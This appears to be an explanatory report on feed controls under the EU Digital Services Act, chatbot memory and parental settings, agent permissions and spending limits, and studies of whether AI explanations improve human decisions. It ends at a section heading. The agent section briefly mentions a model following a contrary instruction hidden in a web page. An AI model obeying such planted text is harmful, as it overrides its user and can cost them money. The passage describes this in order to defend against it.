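### The Digital Services Act and feeds without profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users some control over recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders what a feed shows. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main factors their recommenders use and any options users have for changing them. If there are several options, platforms must let users choose between them directly and easily. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling for each recommender.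 A feed without profiling might show the newest posts from followed accounts or whatever is popular nationally. Article 25 prohibits designs that deceive or manipulate users.

The first court ruling on these feed controls came from a private lawsuit, which Fabbri (2026) describes in *Ineffective by design*. The Dutch organisation Bits of Freedom sued Meta in September 2025, shortly before national elections. Facebook and Instagram had a feed without profiling, but it was hard to find, and the apps switched back to the profiled feed when a user reopened them or moved to another section.

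On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had breached Articles 27(3) and 38. It ordered the company to make the option easy to reach and to keep a user's choice until the user changed it. The court said that having to choose again at every visit led to "choice fatigue". Meta had argued that the changes would take six to twelve months. It made them for Dutch users on 6 January 2026, six days after an extended deadline, although about 4% of users still had the old design in mid-March.

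An appeal court upheld the order that month and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. Fabbri notes that the European Commission has still not explained in detail what Article 27(3) requires, so users elsewhere in the EU may not get the same design.

Regulators are looking at the same problem. According to *DSA tracker #8*, Ireland's media regulator has opened two formal investigations into whether Meta makes its feed options easy to use and whether it steers people away from the feed without profiling. In March 2026, EDRi complained that YouTube's option to turn off profiling was counter-intuitive and hard to reach. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) explains that the Commission's first fine on a very large platform under the Digital Services Act, €120 million for X, concerned other matters,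 such as the misleading design of X's blue checkmarks.

A platform could obey the Amsterdam order and still offer users a poor choice. A user who turns off profiling to avoid weight-loss videos also loses the recommendations she liked. If the only alternative is a feed she finds dull, she may well switch back. Article 38 doesn't require a platform to let her keep the profile and remove one topic from it.

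### Feedback buttons and topic settings

In 2022, the Mozilla Foundation's *Does This Button Work?* tested YouTube's feedback buttons with more than 20,000 volunteers who had installed a browser extension. Compared with pressing a button that did nothing, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations and "Not interested" only 11%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Kaplan and colleagues' seemingly much better result for TikTok's button, because they used it on every video about one topic, while Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube normally.

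Platforms have since introduced settings that let people name a topic in words. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows people a list of interests that a language model has inferred from their activity, and lets them add or remove entries. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built it. When someone adds "painting", the system searches for painting videos, raises their scores and can reserve a few of the top positions for them. Without the search, the candidates might not include any painting videos to promote. The system also counts how many painting videos the user has recently received, so that one request doesn't fill the feed.

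Users rated about 88.5% of the listed interests as accurate. Forty-one percent of the interests they rejected came from videos they had watched without being interested in the subject. Correcting these errors is useful, but the list shows only part of what the recommender has learned about users.

Guo and colleagues report that 79.6% of newly added interests brought at least one matching video the same day, averaged over users who went on to watch more than ten videos. This figure overstates the setting's effect because some of those videos would have appeared anyway. In a randomised test, turning off all the components that respond to an added interest lowered same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points, so roughly 46% of requests would have seemed to work without them. A single matching video is also a low standard for someone who wants a different feed.

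Removing interests seems harder. An improved filter reduced the reappearance of removed topics by only 11.8%. People liked 11.55% of the videos that matched their stated interests and 9.90% of their other recommendations, but spent 10% less time on the matching ones. A platform judging by viewing time could conclude that this control had made the feed worse.

Some people design their own feed or adopt one that somebody else has made. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of custom feeds are available, some with tens of thousands of users. In *PILOT*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) had ten people compare simpler and richer sets of controls on the social network Bluesky. The participants' experience depended more on whether they could check and repair the results than on how many controls they had. A preview that lists the posts a new rule would remove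 may therefore help more than another slider.

### Controls that please without working

People are poor judges of whether a feed control works, because they never see the feed they would otherwise have had. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues gave people settings for a social media feed. Some settings worked and others acted at random. People were more satisfied when they had settings, whether or not the settings worked, and they often blamed themselves when the results were disappointing.

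Meta later ran a large test that separated the effect of offering users new feedback buttons from the effect of using their feedback to change the feed. In *Shape Your Feed*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write buttons suited to each post, such as one naming its subject or style. Some users got only the new buttons, while others got the full system, which also used their feedback to reorder the feed. The table compares both groups with users of the existing product.

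| Measure | New buttons only | Buttons and reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the controls | +3.30% | +2.90% |
| Posts dismissed | +0.68% (could be chance) | −1.70% |
| Posts disliked | −0.13% (could be chance) | −2.74% |

Clicks rose in both groups, but only the reordering reduced the number of posts people disliked. A company that counted only clicks would have called both versions a success. The reduction in disliked posts was small, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that few people use such controls, so most users still get the ordinary ranking.

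The experiment didn't measure satisfaction, so it can't show whether people enjoyed the buttons that changed nothing. But a deployer can copy its design. One group gets the old product, a second gets the new control without its effect, and a third gets the working version. The control without an effect has to be temporary and harmless, which rules out giving a bank's customers a "stop this payment" button that doesn't stop the payment.

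### Why ranking code reveals little about one person's feed

Publishing a platform's ranking code can look like a way to give users the same knowledge as a test. Suppose the code gives each post this score:

score = chance of a like + 10 × chance of a reply

Ana and Ben both have a 10% chance of liking a post about dieting. Ana has a 1% chance of replying and Ben has an 8% chance, so the post scores 0.2 for her and 0.9 for him. Anyone can read the formula and see that replies count ten times as much as likes. But the 1% and 8% come from a neural network trained on many people's behaviour, and the code doesn't show why it gave Ben the higher number. Guo and colleagues write that recommenders store what they learn about preferences in forms that people can't inspect or change.

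Ben would also need his own stored data, the trained network and the list of candidate posts for that day. Twitter published much of its ranking code in 2023 but withheld the trained models and the data behind them. That kind of release lets researchers check whether the company favours certain kinds of post. Ben would benefit more from a setting that removes diet posts and a test showing how many it removes.

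### Memory, data and parental settings in chatbots

A chatbot with memory stores notes about a user or searches earlier conversations, then adds what it finds to the text the model receives. Turning memory off should keep that text out. A user can test this by telling the chatbot an invented fact, such as a peanut allergy, then asking for a snack recipe in several new conversations, some with memory on and some with it off. If recipes without peanuts are just as common with memory off, either the setting has failed or the chatbot rarely suggests peanuts anyway. Making the same request from an account that was never told about the allergy can help show which.

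Deleting a conversation may not delete what the chatbot learned from it. When OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in 2024, it kept saved memories separate from conversations, so a user had to delete both. The peanut test can also detect memories that remain after a user deletes a conversation.

Providers should test personalisation settings for side effects. A customer who asks for shorter answers can count the words before and after, but a bank should also check that the short answers still mention the repayment charge. If a chatbot remembers that someone dislikes risk, the bank should ask it the same factual questions from an account with that memory and one without. The answers may differ in tone but should give the same rules on early repayment.

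Users can't test whether a setting keeps their conversations out of training. Any effect would appear months later in another model, mixed with the effects of a huge amount of other text. They have to rely on the provider's records, preferably with an auditor tracing a sample of conversations through its systems. Opting out also doesn't remove anything from models the provider has already trained.

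Parental settings involve two users who want different things. In September 2025, OpenAI began letting parents link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager couldn't use it, and turn off features such as memory and image generation. These settings apply only to the linked account, so a teenager can avoid them by opening another one. A useful test would therefore measure both whether each setting works and what a determined 14-year-old can still do.

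Figures from social media suggest that very few families use optional controls. *Measuring Risk I*, a Knight-Georgetown Institute report, compares what platforms told EU regulators with internal documents from US lawsuits. It reports that only 0.15% of minors on Facebook were enrolled in parental supervision in March 2025. More families may use chatbot controls, but a provider that presents them as protection for children should publish the share of children they cover.

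### Permissions, previews and spending limits for agents

An agent is an AI system that takes actions through other software, such as sending an email or paying for a train ticket. Controls matter more for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent's mistake can cost money before anyone reads the output. The main controls are permissions for each kind of action, a preview of what the agent is about to do, a way to undo it, and a spending limit.

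A limit works best when it is enforced outside the model. If a user writes "never spend more than £50" in the instructions, the model may fail to apply the rule, misread a price in dollars or follow a contrary instruction hidden in a web page. If the card issuer refuses any payment above £50, the payment fails even when the model makes one of these mistakes. To test the limit, the user can ask the agent to buy something for £60, then two things for £30 each. If both £30 purchases go through, the limit applies only to single payments, and the user needs a daily limit as well.

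A preview has to show exactly what the agent will do. A user who sees only "Send the report to the team?" can't spot a wrong address, but could if the preview showed the full list of recipients and the attached file. The agent should ask before doing something that can't be undone, such as sending an email, which someone may read right away. It can act first when undo restores the earlier state, as it can after moving a file or changing a calendar entry.

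Asking users to approve every action doesn't work, because they stop reading the requests. Suppose an agent asks for approval 60 times a day, and one request a week would cause harm. If each request takes ten seconds to read properly, the user has to spend 70 minutes a week reading to catch the harmful one. She learns from the other 419 that pressing "Approve" is safe. People behaved similarly with phone apps. Felt and colleagues found in *Android Permissions* (2012) that only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app.

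If a user limits what an agent can access, the agent can work within those limits without asking permission each time. The user might let it read and change files in one folder and visit two websites, while the operating system blocks everything else. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that restricting its coding agent this way had cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. The remaining requests are more likely to be unusual, so the user has more reason to read them.

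| Action | Permission |
|---|---|
| Read the calendar | Allow without asking |
| Write an email | Allow the draft; the user presses "Send" |
| Pay a known company up to £50 | Allow, with a daily total of £100 that the bank enforces |
| Pay someone new | Show the name, account and amount, then ask |
| Delete a file | Move it to a bin for 30 days |

An "Always allow" button also reduces the number of questions, but it can remove the protection those questions provide. If a user presses it while paying for a train ticket, the permission should cover only that company and that kind of purchase, and expire when the trip is booked. A permission for all payments on all websites would be much broader than what she thought she was agreeing to.

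### Letting people adjust a forecast

Loan officers, doctors and planners often receive a model's estimate and decide what to do with it. In 2018, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting model if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. Their forecasts also became more accurate. The participants knew nothing about how the model worked, so the study did not show whether an explanation could have had the same effect.

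Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested both transparency and user control. They asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time, with a bonus for accuracy. The model was additive, like the glass-box models used for lending, and participants learned that its predictions were off by 80 bikes on average. Half the participants saw curves showing how each input affected the predictions. One group had to choose between using the model's predictions unchanged and making their own. A second group could choose to use the model and adjust its predictions by up to 50 bikes, and a third could change them freely.

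| Adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Average error, in bikes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 128 |
| Up to 50 bikes | 73.9% | 110 |
| Any amount | No choice offered | 100 |

Seeing the curves made little difference. Among participants who had a choice, 63.9% of those who saw the curves chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't, a gap that could easily be due to chance. People who saw the curves also had slightly smaller errors, but Bohlen and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting an effect that small would have required almost 1,300 participants. Participants saw the curves only once, before they knew they would have to choose, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit from explaining each prediction.

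Even people who could adjust the model's predictions freely were off by an average of 100 bikes, compared with 80 for the model alone. Adjustment seems to have helped mainly by persuading people to use the model. In that respect it resembles a placebo, although people's changes did take effect, and it would probably make them more willing to use a bad model too. Some adjustments were good, however, and 67 of the 68 participants who beat the model had seen its predictions.

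A lender could let loan officers move an estimate by up to five percentage points and require a reason for each change. Larger changes would go to a second officer, so staff could still correct an obviously wrong estimate. The lender should store the original and adjusted figures, then compare both with what borrowers did. If the adjustments make estimates less accurate, or lower them more often for one group of applicants, the lender should narrow the limit or give officers better information.

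### Defaults and harms that settings can't fix

Most people keep the settings they are given. According to KGI, only 1.5% of TikTok users turned on screen-time breaks between January 2024 and January 2025. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers wouldn't use an optional reminder to take a break. A control that works perfectly for the people who use it can therefore have little effect across all users. If "Not interested" cuts a topic from 30.5% of a feed to 4.75%, but only 2% of users press it as persistently as Kaplan and colleagues' accounts did, the average across all users falls only to 30.0%.

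That helps to reconcile their result with the Commission's case against TikTok, because a button that works in a laboratory may still do too little if users seldom press it. The European Commission announced on 6 November 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, that repeated videos about sadness, isolation or body image could harm users' mental health. Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that the Commission considers measures such as the "Not interested" button ineffective at reducing how often TikTok recommends harmful content. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can respond before a final decision.

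The case rests on Articles 34 and 35, which require very large platforms to assess and reduce risks from their own design. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, criticises TikTok for measuring its user tools "by adoption, not effect". A platform needs to measure both, because multiplying the share of people who use a tool by its effect on them gives a rough estimate of its overall benefit.

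The Commission wants TikTok to make its controls easier to reach, give stated preferences more weight, and stop using viewing time to choose videos. Ending the use of viewing time would protect people who never open the settings, but it could make the feed less appealing to those who were happy with it. A platform should therefore test a new default on a random group and keep the old one available as a choice.

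Companies have a reason to prefer optional controls. KGI found that TikTok's leadership at first required new screen-time tools to reduce use by no more than 5%. Under that rule, the heaviest teenage users would still have spent nearly six hours a day on the app. Controls also shift work to users. In February 2026, the Commission objected that TikTok's parental controls required "additional time and skills from parents", according to The Jakarta Post's *EU tells TikTok to change addictive design* (2026). Such controls are harder to use for parents who work nights or don't read the app's language well.

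Some harms remain even if everyone uses the settings. A teenager who removes diet videos from her own feed will still hear about them at school from classmates who see them. A woman who asks a lender for a human decision may avoid a model that underestimates women's chances of repaying, but the model will still refuse other women until the lender corrects it.

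## Testing whether explanations improve users' decisions

A loan officer who can override a model's estimate has to judge when the estimate is wrong, and deployers often show officers an explanation to help them. To test whether explanations help, a lender can take past applications with known outcomes and randomly assign officers to three groups. The first group sees only the applications, the second also sees the model's estimates, and the third sees the applications, the estimates and the explanations.

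The effect of the explanation is the difference between the decisions of officers who saw it alongside the model's output and those of officers who saw the output alone. Comparing the first group with officers who had no AI would count the effect of the output as part of the effect of the explanation. The lender should also record how well the model does by itself, because officers who do worse than the model are adding mistakes.

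A test of explanations has to include some cases where the model is wrong. If all its advice is right, anything that makes people accept more of it will look like an improvement. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers used only cases where the advice was correct. They acknowledge that the effect could have been different with wrong advice.

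Researchers often test the same people in all three conditions in turn. This needs fewer participants, but the explanations usually come last, so improvement from practice can be mistaken for a benefit of the explanations. Showing half the participants explained outputs before plain ones, with different cases for each, reduces this problem.

### Equal scores and more overreliance

Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and people decide with and without explanations.

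| | Output only | Output and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 72 of 80 (90%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 8 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 72 + 8 = 80 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

The explanations reduced underreliance (rejecting a right output) by four cases and increased overreliance (accepting a wrong one) by four. Both groups therefore score 80, and reporting only accuracy would hide the change. People with explanations caught only four of the model's mistakes, compared with eight without them. Missing these mistakes matters because one fault in a model can affect every similar applicant.

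The equal scores also depend on the model's accuracy. If the economy changes and the model is right on only 60 cases, the same acceptance rates give 70 correct decisions without explanations and 65 with them. If the model is right on 90 cases, the rates give 85 correct decisions without explanations and 87.5 with them. A lender should report both acceptance rates so it can recalculate the result when the model's accuracy changes.

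Measuring overreliance takes more data than measuring accuracy, because only decisions on wrong outputs count. To detect a rise from 60% to 80% reliably, the lender needs about 80 such decisions in each group. If one output in five is wrong, each group needs about 400 decisions in total, and more if a few officers make all of them.

### Trust and satisfaction ratings

Asking people whether they trust a system is much easier than finding out whether they decide well with it. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that 57 measured trust, 41 of them mainly by asking participants. Higher trust might be an improvement if people had been ignoring accurate advice. But in the example above, the group with explanations might well report more trust even though it catches half as many mistakes.

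In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025), Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues watched psychologists at a Danish online clinic use a screening model on invented patient records. The psychologists liked seeing the model's uncertainty and the factors for and against each prediction. Interview comments like these can help a developer improve the design, but they don't show whether the psychologists would have sent more patients to the right treatment with this information.

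Confidence can rise without any gain in accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered hard questions alone, then saw an AI's answer, then an explanation of it. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation, while their confidence increased. Someone who is more confident in a wrong answer is probably less likely to check it.

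### The most an explanation can add

Before running an experiment, a deployer can estimate whether an explanation could improve users' decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines three values for this purpose. It starts with a decision task, which consists of the possible actions, the possible states of the world, and a score for each action in each state. R(…) is the best average score an ideal reasoner could get using the information in brackets.

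theoretic value = R(all inputs) − R(no information about the case)

human-complementary value = R(all inputs) − R(people's own decisions)

behavioural value = people's average score with the explanation − their average score without it

Suppose 60 of 100 loan applicants would repay and each correct decision scores one point. A lender that knew nothing about individual applicants would approve everyone and score 60. An ideal reasoner using everything in the files would score 85, so the theoretic value is 25 points. If officers who see the model's output but no explanation score 72, and their approvals and refusals are each right more often than wrong, the human-complementary value is 13 points. If officers with explanations score 74, the behavioural value is 2 points, and 11 points of possible improvement remain.

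The theoretic value is the same for every explanation method, because it measures how much the case information matters. If it were only one point, no explanation could help much, and the lender could skip the experiment.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal reasoner who already has the inputs and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation:

R(inputs, prediction, explanation) = R(inputs, prediction)

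A fixed procedure, such as SHAP, computes the explanation from the inputs and the prediction. A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell holds that if someone can derive one set of information from another without any further knowledge of the outcome, the original set supports decisions at least as good. This applies in both directions here, because a user with the inputs and the prediction can compute the explanation, and a user who also has the explanation can discard it. The best possible score is therefore the same with or without the explanation.

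Explanations can therefore help only because real people use information and make choices imperfectly. An officer with 30 fields to read may overlook a missed payment that an explanation would list first. Guo and colleagues describe two such limits. Some people take in the inputs imprecisely and may find an explanation easier to use than the full file. Others judge the odds correctly but choose inconsistently.

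The proof assumes that the reasoner knows how the inputs, predictions and outcomes are related, including how often the model is wrong about each kind of case. Few users know this, so an explanation may alert them to a fault. The proof also doesn't apply to someone who can't see all the inputs. For example, an officer who gets only a score learns something new from "two missed payments in March". But the proof still puts the burden of argument on suppliers who say an explanation will help, and they should be able to name what users are missing.

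Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that the room for improvement differed greatly between them. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did badly without help. Highlighting the words that LIME identified as important raised their accuracy by ten percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by eight. But highlighting random words raised it by seven, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from something other than the information in the explanations, such as people reading more carefully.

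In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The effect of explanations on their accuracy ranged from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of one. The explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, so researchers could have predicted the result from a small pilot without explanations. A lender that does run the full experiment could add a group that sees random explanations, provided the experiment uses only past cases.

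### The meta-analysis of human-AI decisions

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, combining 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Guo and colleagues describe this as 370 studies, but one experiment can supply several effect sizes. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results below are in standard deviations.

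| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Whether a study provided explanations made no significant difference to either comparison, and neither did showing the AI's confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give explanations and confidence displays less attention.

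That advice is too strong for the evidence. The analysis mostly compares studies that included explanations with studies that didn't, and those studies also differed in their tasks, participants and models. A useful explanation in one study could offset a harmful one in another. The result is good evidence against assuming that explanations generally help, but it doesn't show that a particular explanation is useless.

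The relative skill of people and the AI seems to matter more than explanations do. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, an AI judging whether hotel reviews were fake was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. When the task was classifying bird photographs, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and the combination 90%. People who know a subject well are probably better at noticing when the AI is wrong.

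In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues suspected that participants also lacked the chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which people were told the right answer after each case. Among conditions with explanations, human and AI together did 0.30 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone when people got this feedback, and 0.31 standard deviations worse when they didn't.

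This is plausible, since people can't learn which explanations accompany mistakes if nobody tells them about the mistakes, but the evidence is thin. Only 24 effect sizes involved both explanations and feedback, and the range for their average is −0.18 to 0.48. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that none of the studies assigned feedback at random. A lender can run an experiment that does. Feedback on new loans takes years, but officers can practise on old ones and see after each decision whether the borrower repaid.

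### Experiments with clinicians

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images in each of three stages. The model's explanations showed parts of earlier images that it rated as similar.

In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians to choose insulin doses for 40 cases and compared their choices with those of an expert panel. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a third experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans.

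| Task | Alone | With AI output | With output and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal age, average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Insulin dose, average error | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |
| Brain scans, share correct | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

Results improve at each step in every row, but in all three studies the extra gain from the explanation could be due to chance. With eight or ten clinicians, a modest real benefit would be hard to detect. The insulin study is easy to misreport because the AI with explanations was significantly better than no AI, but not significantly better than the AI's dose alone.

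Clinicians estimating fetal age responded very differently to explanations, which the average doesn't show. After seeing explanations, one went from agreeing with the model 49% of the time to 98%, while another dropped from 97% to 69%. Some made larger errors than before. The clinicians' age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Those who called the explanations helpful did tend to improve more, so their opinions were somewhat informative, but Nicolson and colleagues could collect those opinions only after the test. They also cite earlier work that found no such link.

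Nicolson and colleagues count reliance as appropriate when a clinician follows the model where its estimate is better than the clinician's, and ignores it where its estimate is worse. Reliance was appropriate in 65.8% of cases without explanations and 69.2% with them, a difference that could again be due to chance. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by following it more often, and overreliance wasn't the main problem. They were estimating age by eye, which they don't do in normal practice.

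In the insulin study, clinicians with one to three years' experience improved, while more experienced ones barely changed. Both groups became more confident. The junior clinicians may have improved partly because He and colleagues built medical knowledge into the explanations, so they may have learned about insulin as well as about the model.

That method can hide dangerous faults in a model. In one case, the explanation originally showed that a rise in blood sugar after a smaller dose had lowered the recommended dose. The researchers considered this medically wrong and constrained the explanation method to show the rise as increasing the dose instead. This changed the explanation but not the model. If the model really was lowering the dose for that reason, the more sensible explanation would conceal the error.

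He and colleagues also tested faulty explanations on ten cases by shuffling which factor went with which effect. The system's benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior clinicians. However, the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the drop may have come from clinicians becoming less confident because they noticed something was wrong. It would have been more useful to count separately how many wrong doses clinicians accepted.

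### Explanations of a deliberately biased model

Regulators hope that explanations will let people catch a faulty model, and Jabbour and colleagues tested this. Clinicians read nine written cases and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the patient's breathing failure (HealthDay, 2023). Two cases came without AI to establish a baseline. According to MDedge, 226 clinicians were in the group with explanations and 231 in the group without.

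According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered diagnostic accuracy by over 11 percentage points. When explanations accompanied those predictions, accuracy still fell by about nine points. A standard model with explanations raised accuracy by over four points.

The explanations did reveal the fault. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians saw the highlighting but mostly followed the model anyway. They may have taken the highlighted area as a place to look for disease. This kind of image shows where a model detected something, but the clinician has to work out what it detected and whether that makes sense.

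This study is the strongest evidence against relying on explanations as a safeguard, because it was large and the researchers knew exactly what was wrong with the model. However, it used written cases, and clinicians had little opportunity to learn about the model. A clinician who saw the same odd highlighting every week might eventually report it.

### What separates the positive results

*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025) reports clearer benefits. In 2019, the researchers asked 4,302 online workers whether sentences from radiology reports described something normal or abnormal. Randomly assigned groups saw no AI output, only a prediction, or a prediction and the words it was based on, such as "normal" and "clear". The researchers took the majority answer for each sentence, then looked at the sentences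 that the group without AI had got wrong.

| AI's prediction | Correct with prediction only | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 76.4% | 88.9% |
| Wrong | 25% | 50% |

In the second row, explanations helped people reject bad advice, which is unusual. Genc and colleagues suggest that people noticed when the AI cited irrelevant words, such as "left" or "canal", as signs of disease. A list of words may be easier to judge than a highlighted area of an X-ray, which could be why these readers rejected bad advice more successfully than the clinicians with the biased model.

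The figures describe majorities of at least three people, so one patient reading a report alone would probably do worse. There was no significant benefit for sentences that the group without AI had already got right. The paper's abstract states that explanations worked best when the AI was confident, but its regression shows the gain when confidence was low. The regression result makes more sense, since people have more to gain from checking a doubtful prediction.

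A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found that explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Acceptance of wrong advice rose from 60.0% to 62.3%, but that difference could be due to chance. At those rates, if an AI were right in 80 of 100 cases, users would make about 67 correct decisions with explanations and 64 without. The researchers warn that this gain doesn't show people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

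*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found a result closer to the example of equal scores. Explanations written by a language model made people rely more on predictions, largely on the wrong ones, and accuracy hardly changed. People were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw the prediction without an explanation. A fluent argument for a wrong answer can be as convincing as one for a right answer, as the chatbot experiments also suggested.

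Explanations have helped most where people were weak at the task and could check the reason against something in front of them. The radiology sentences fit this description, and the junior clinicians' insulin doses do to some extent. Explanations helped less where people already did well, as with product reviews, or where they couldn't tell a bad reason from a good one. This pattern comes from a few very different studies, so it can help a deployer choose what to test but can't replace testing.

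Counting positive studies exaggerates the benefit of explanations. Strong and colleagues' review included 53 healthcare studies of explanations or displays of uncertainty, of which 38 reported better understanding or accuracy. Twenty-two found that some formats increased mental effort or overreliance, so at least seven reported both a benefit and a drawback. Better understanding doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions, and a study that compares AI plus explanations with no AI can find a benefit even if the explanations add nothing.

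### Designs that reduce overreliance

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that make people think for themselves by having them answer before they see the AI's output, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company choosing by user satisfaction would have rejected the most effective ones.

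Answering first can also make people stick with their own wrong answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of initial confidence cut the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. Participants' final answers were right about half the time, although the researchers had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time. Everyone in that experiment answered first, so it can't show how much of the gap came from doing so.

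Answering first also takes time. Suppose it adds two minutes per case for a loan officer. Over 100 cases like those in the first table, officers with explanations who answer first accept 74 right outputs instead of 76, and 12 wrong ones instead of 16. They make 82 correct decisions instead of 80 but spend 200 extra minutes, or 100 minutes for each mistake avoided. That is worthwhile to prevent a £4,000 default, but not a badly sorted email. If the whole improvement comes from the 20 applications closest to the lender's limit, asking for a first answer only on those reduces the extra time to 20 minutes for each mistake avoided.

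Showing uncertainty takes less time, but users need a way to act on it. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people see an AI's verdict on a factual claim and how certain the AI is. Some groups also see an explanation of either the verdict or the uncertainty. Participants can use the verdict or choose to do more research. This choice is closer to real work than a forced yes or no, and it lets researchers see whether people check the right cases.

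If the model is wrong on 20% of cases and officers send 15 of 100 for more research, picking at random would catch three mistakes. If they catch nine, the display is helping them choose. At 20 minutes each, the 15 checks take five hours whether they find three mistakes or nine.

A prompt can also name the thing to check. The officer can look up the answer to "Does this missed payment belong to this customer?", whereas "Are you sure?" mostly just adds a click. For the biased X-ray model, a prompt might have been "Is bone density relevant to this diagnosis?" If prompts appeared on every case, people would soon click through them as they do with permission requests, so prompts should appear only where testing shows that people accept many wrong outputs.

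Explanations need not slow people down much. In the fetal-age study, clinicians took 17.2 seconds per image without explanations and 19.6 seconds with them, a difference that could be due to chance. But an explanation that people can read in two seconds may not lead them to check anything.

If a model clearly beats its users on one part of a task, sometimes the better remedy is for the deployer to give it that part and leave them the rest. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the work in advance like this. On average, the combination beat both the people and the AI alone by 0.22 standard deviations, but with so few results that could easily be chance. A lender could let the model estimate risk from recorded data, so that officers spend less time second-guessing its arithmetic and more time checking the records and looking for facts it lacks, such as a new job.

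## Showing that the system benefits the people it serves

An AI system can help staff make better decisions without benefiting the people they serve. To find out whether those people benefit, a deployer needs evidence about what happens to them. Some doctors and philosophers think such evidence matters more than any explanation of the system. In their view, a hospital may use a well-tested system that nobody understands, as it already does with some medicines.

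Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than fifty years, and researchers still aren't sure why it helps. But convincing explanations have led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons treating breast cancer used to remove as much tissue as they could, believing that this made the cancer less likely to return, until trials proved them wrong. Researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them, but stopped the trial early because these people got cancer and died more often than the comparison group.

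In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) described how methods for explaining medical AI can fail individual patients. They recommended testing models rigorously on new patients, both from the hospitals that supplied the training data and from elsewhere, and warned against requiring explainability for models in clinical use.

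### Where the comparison with medicines breaks down

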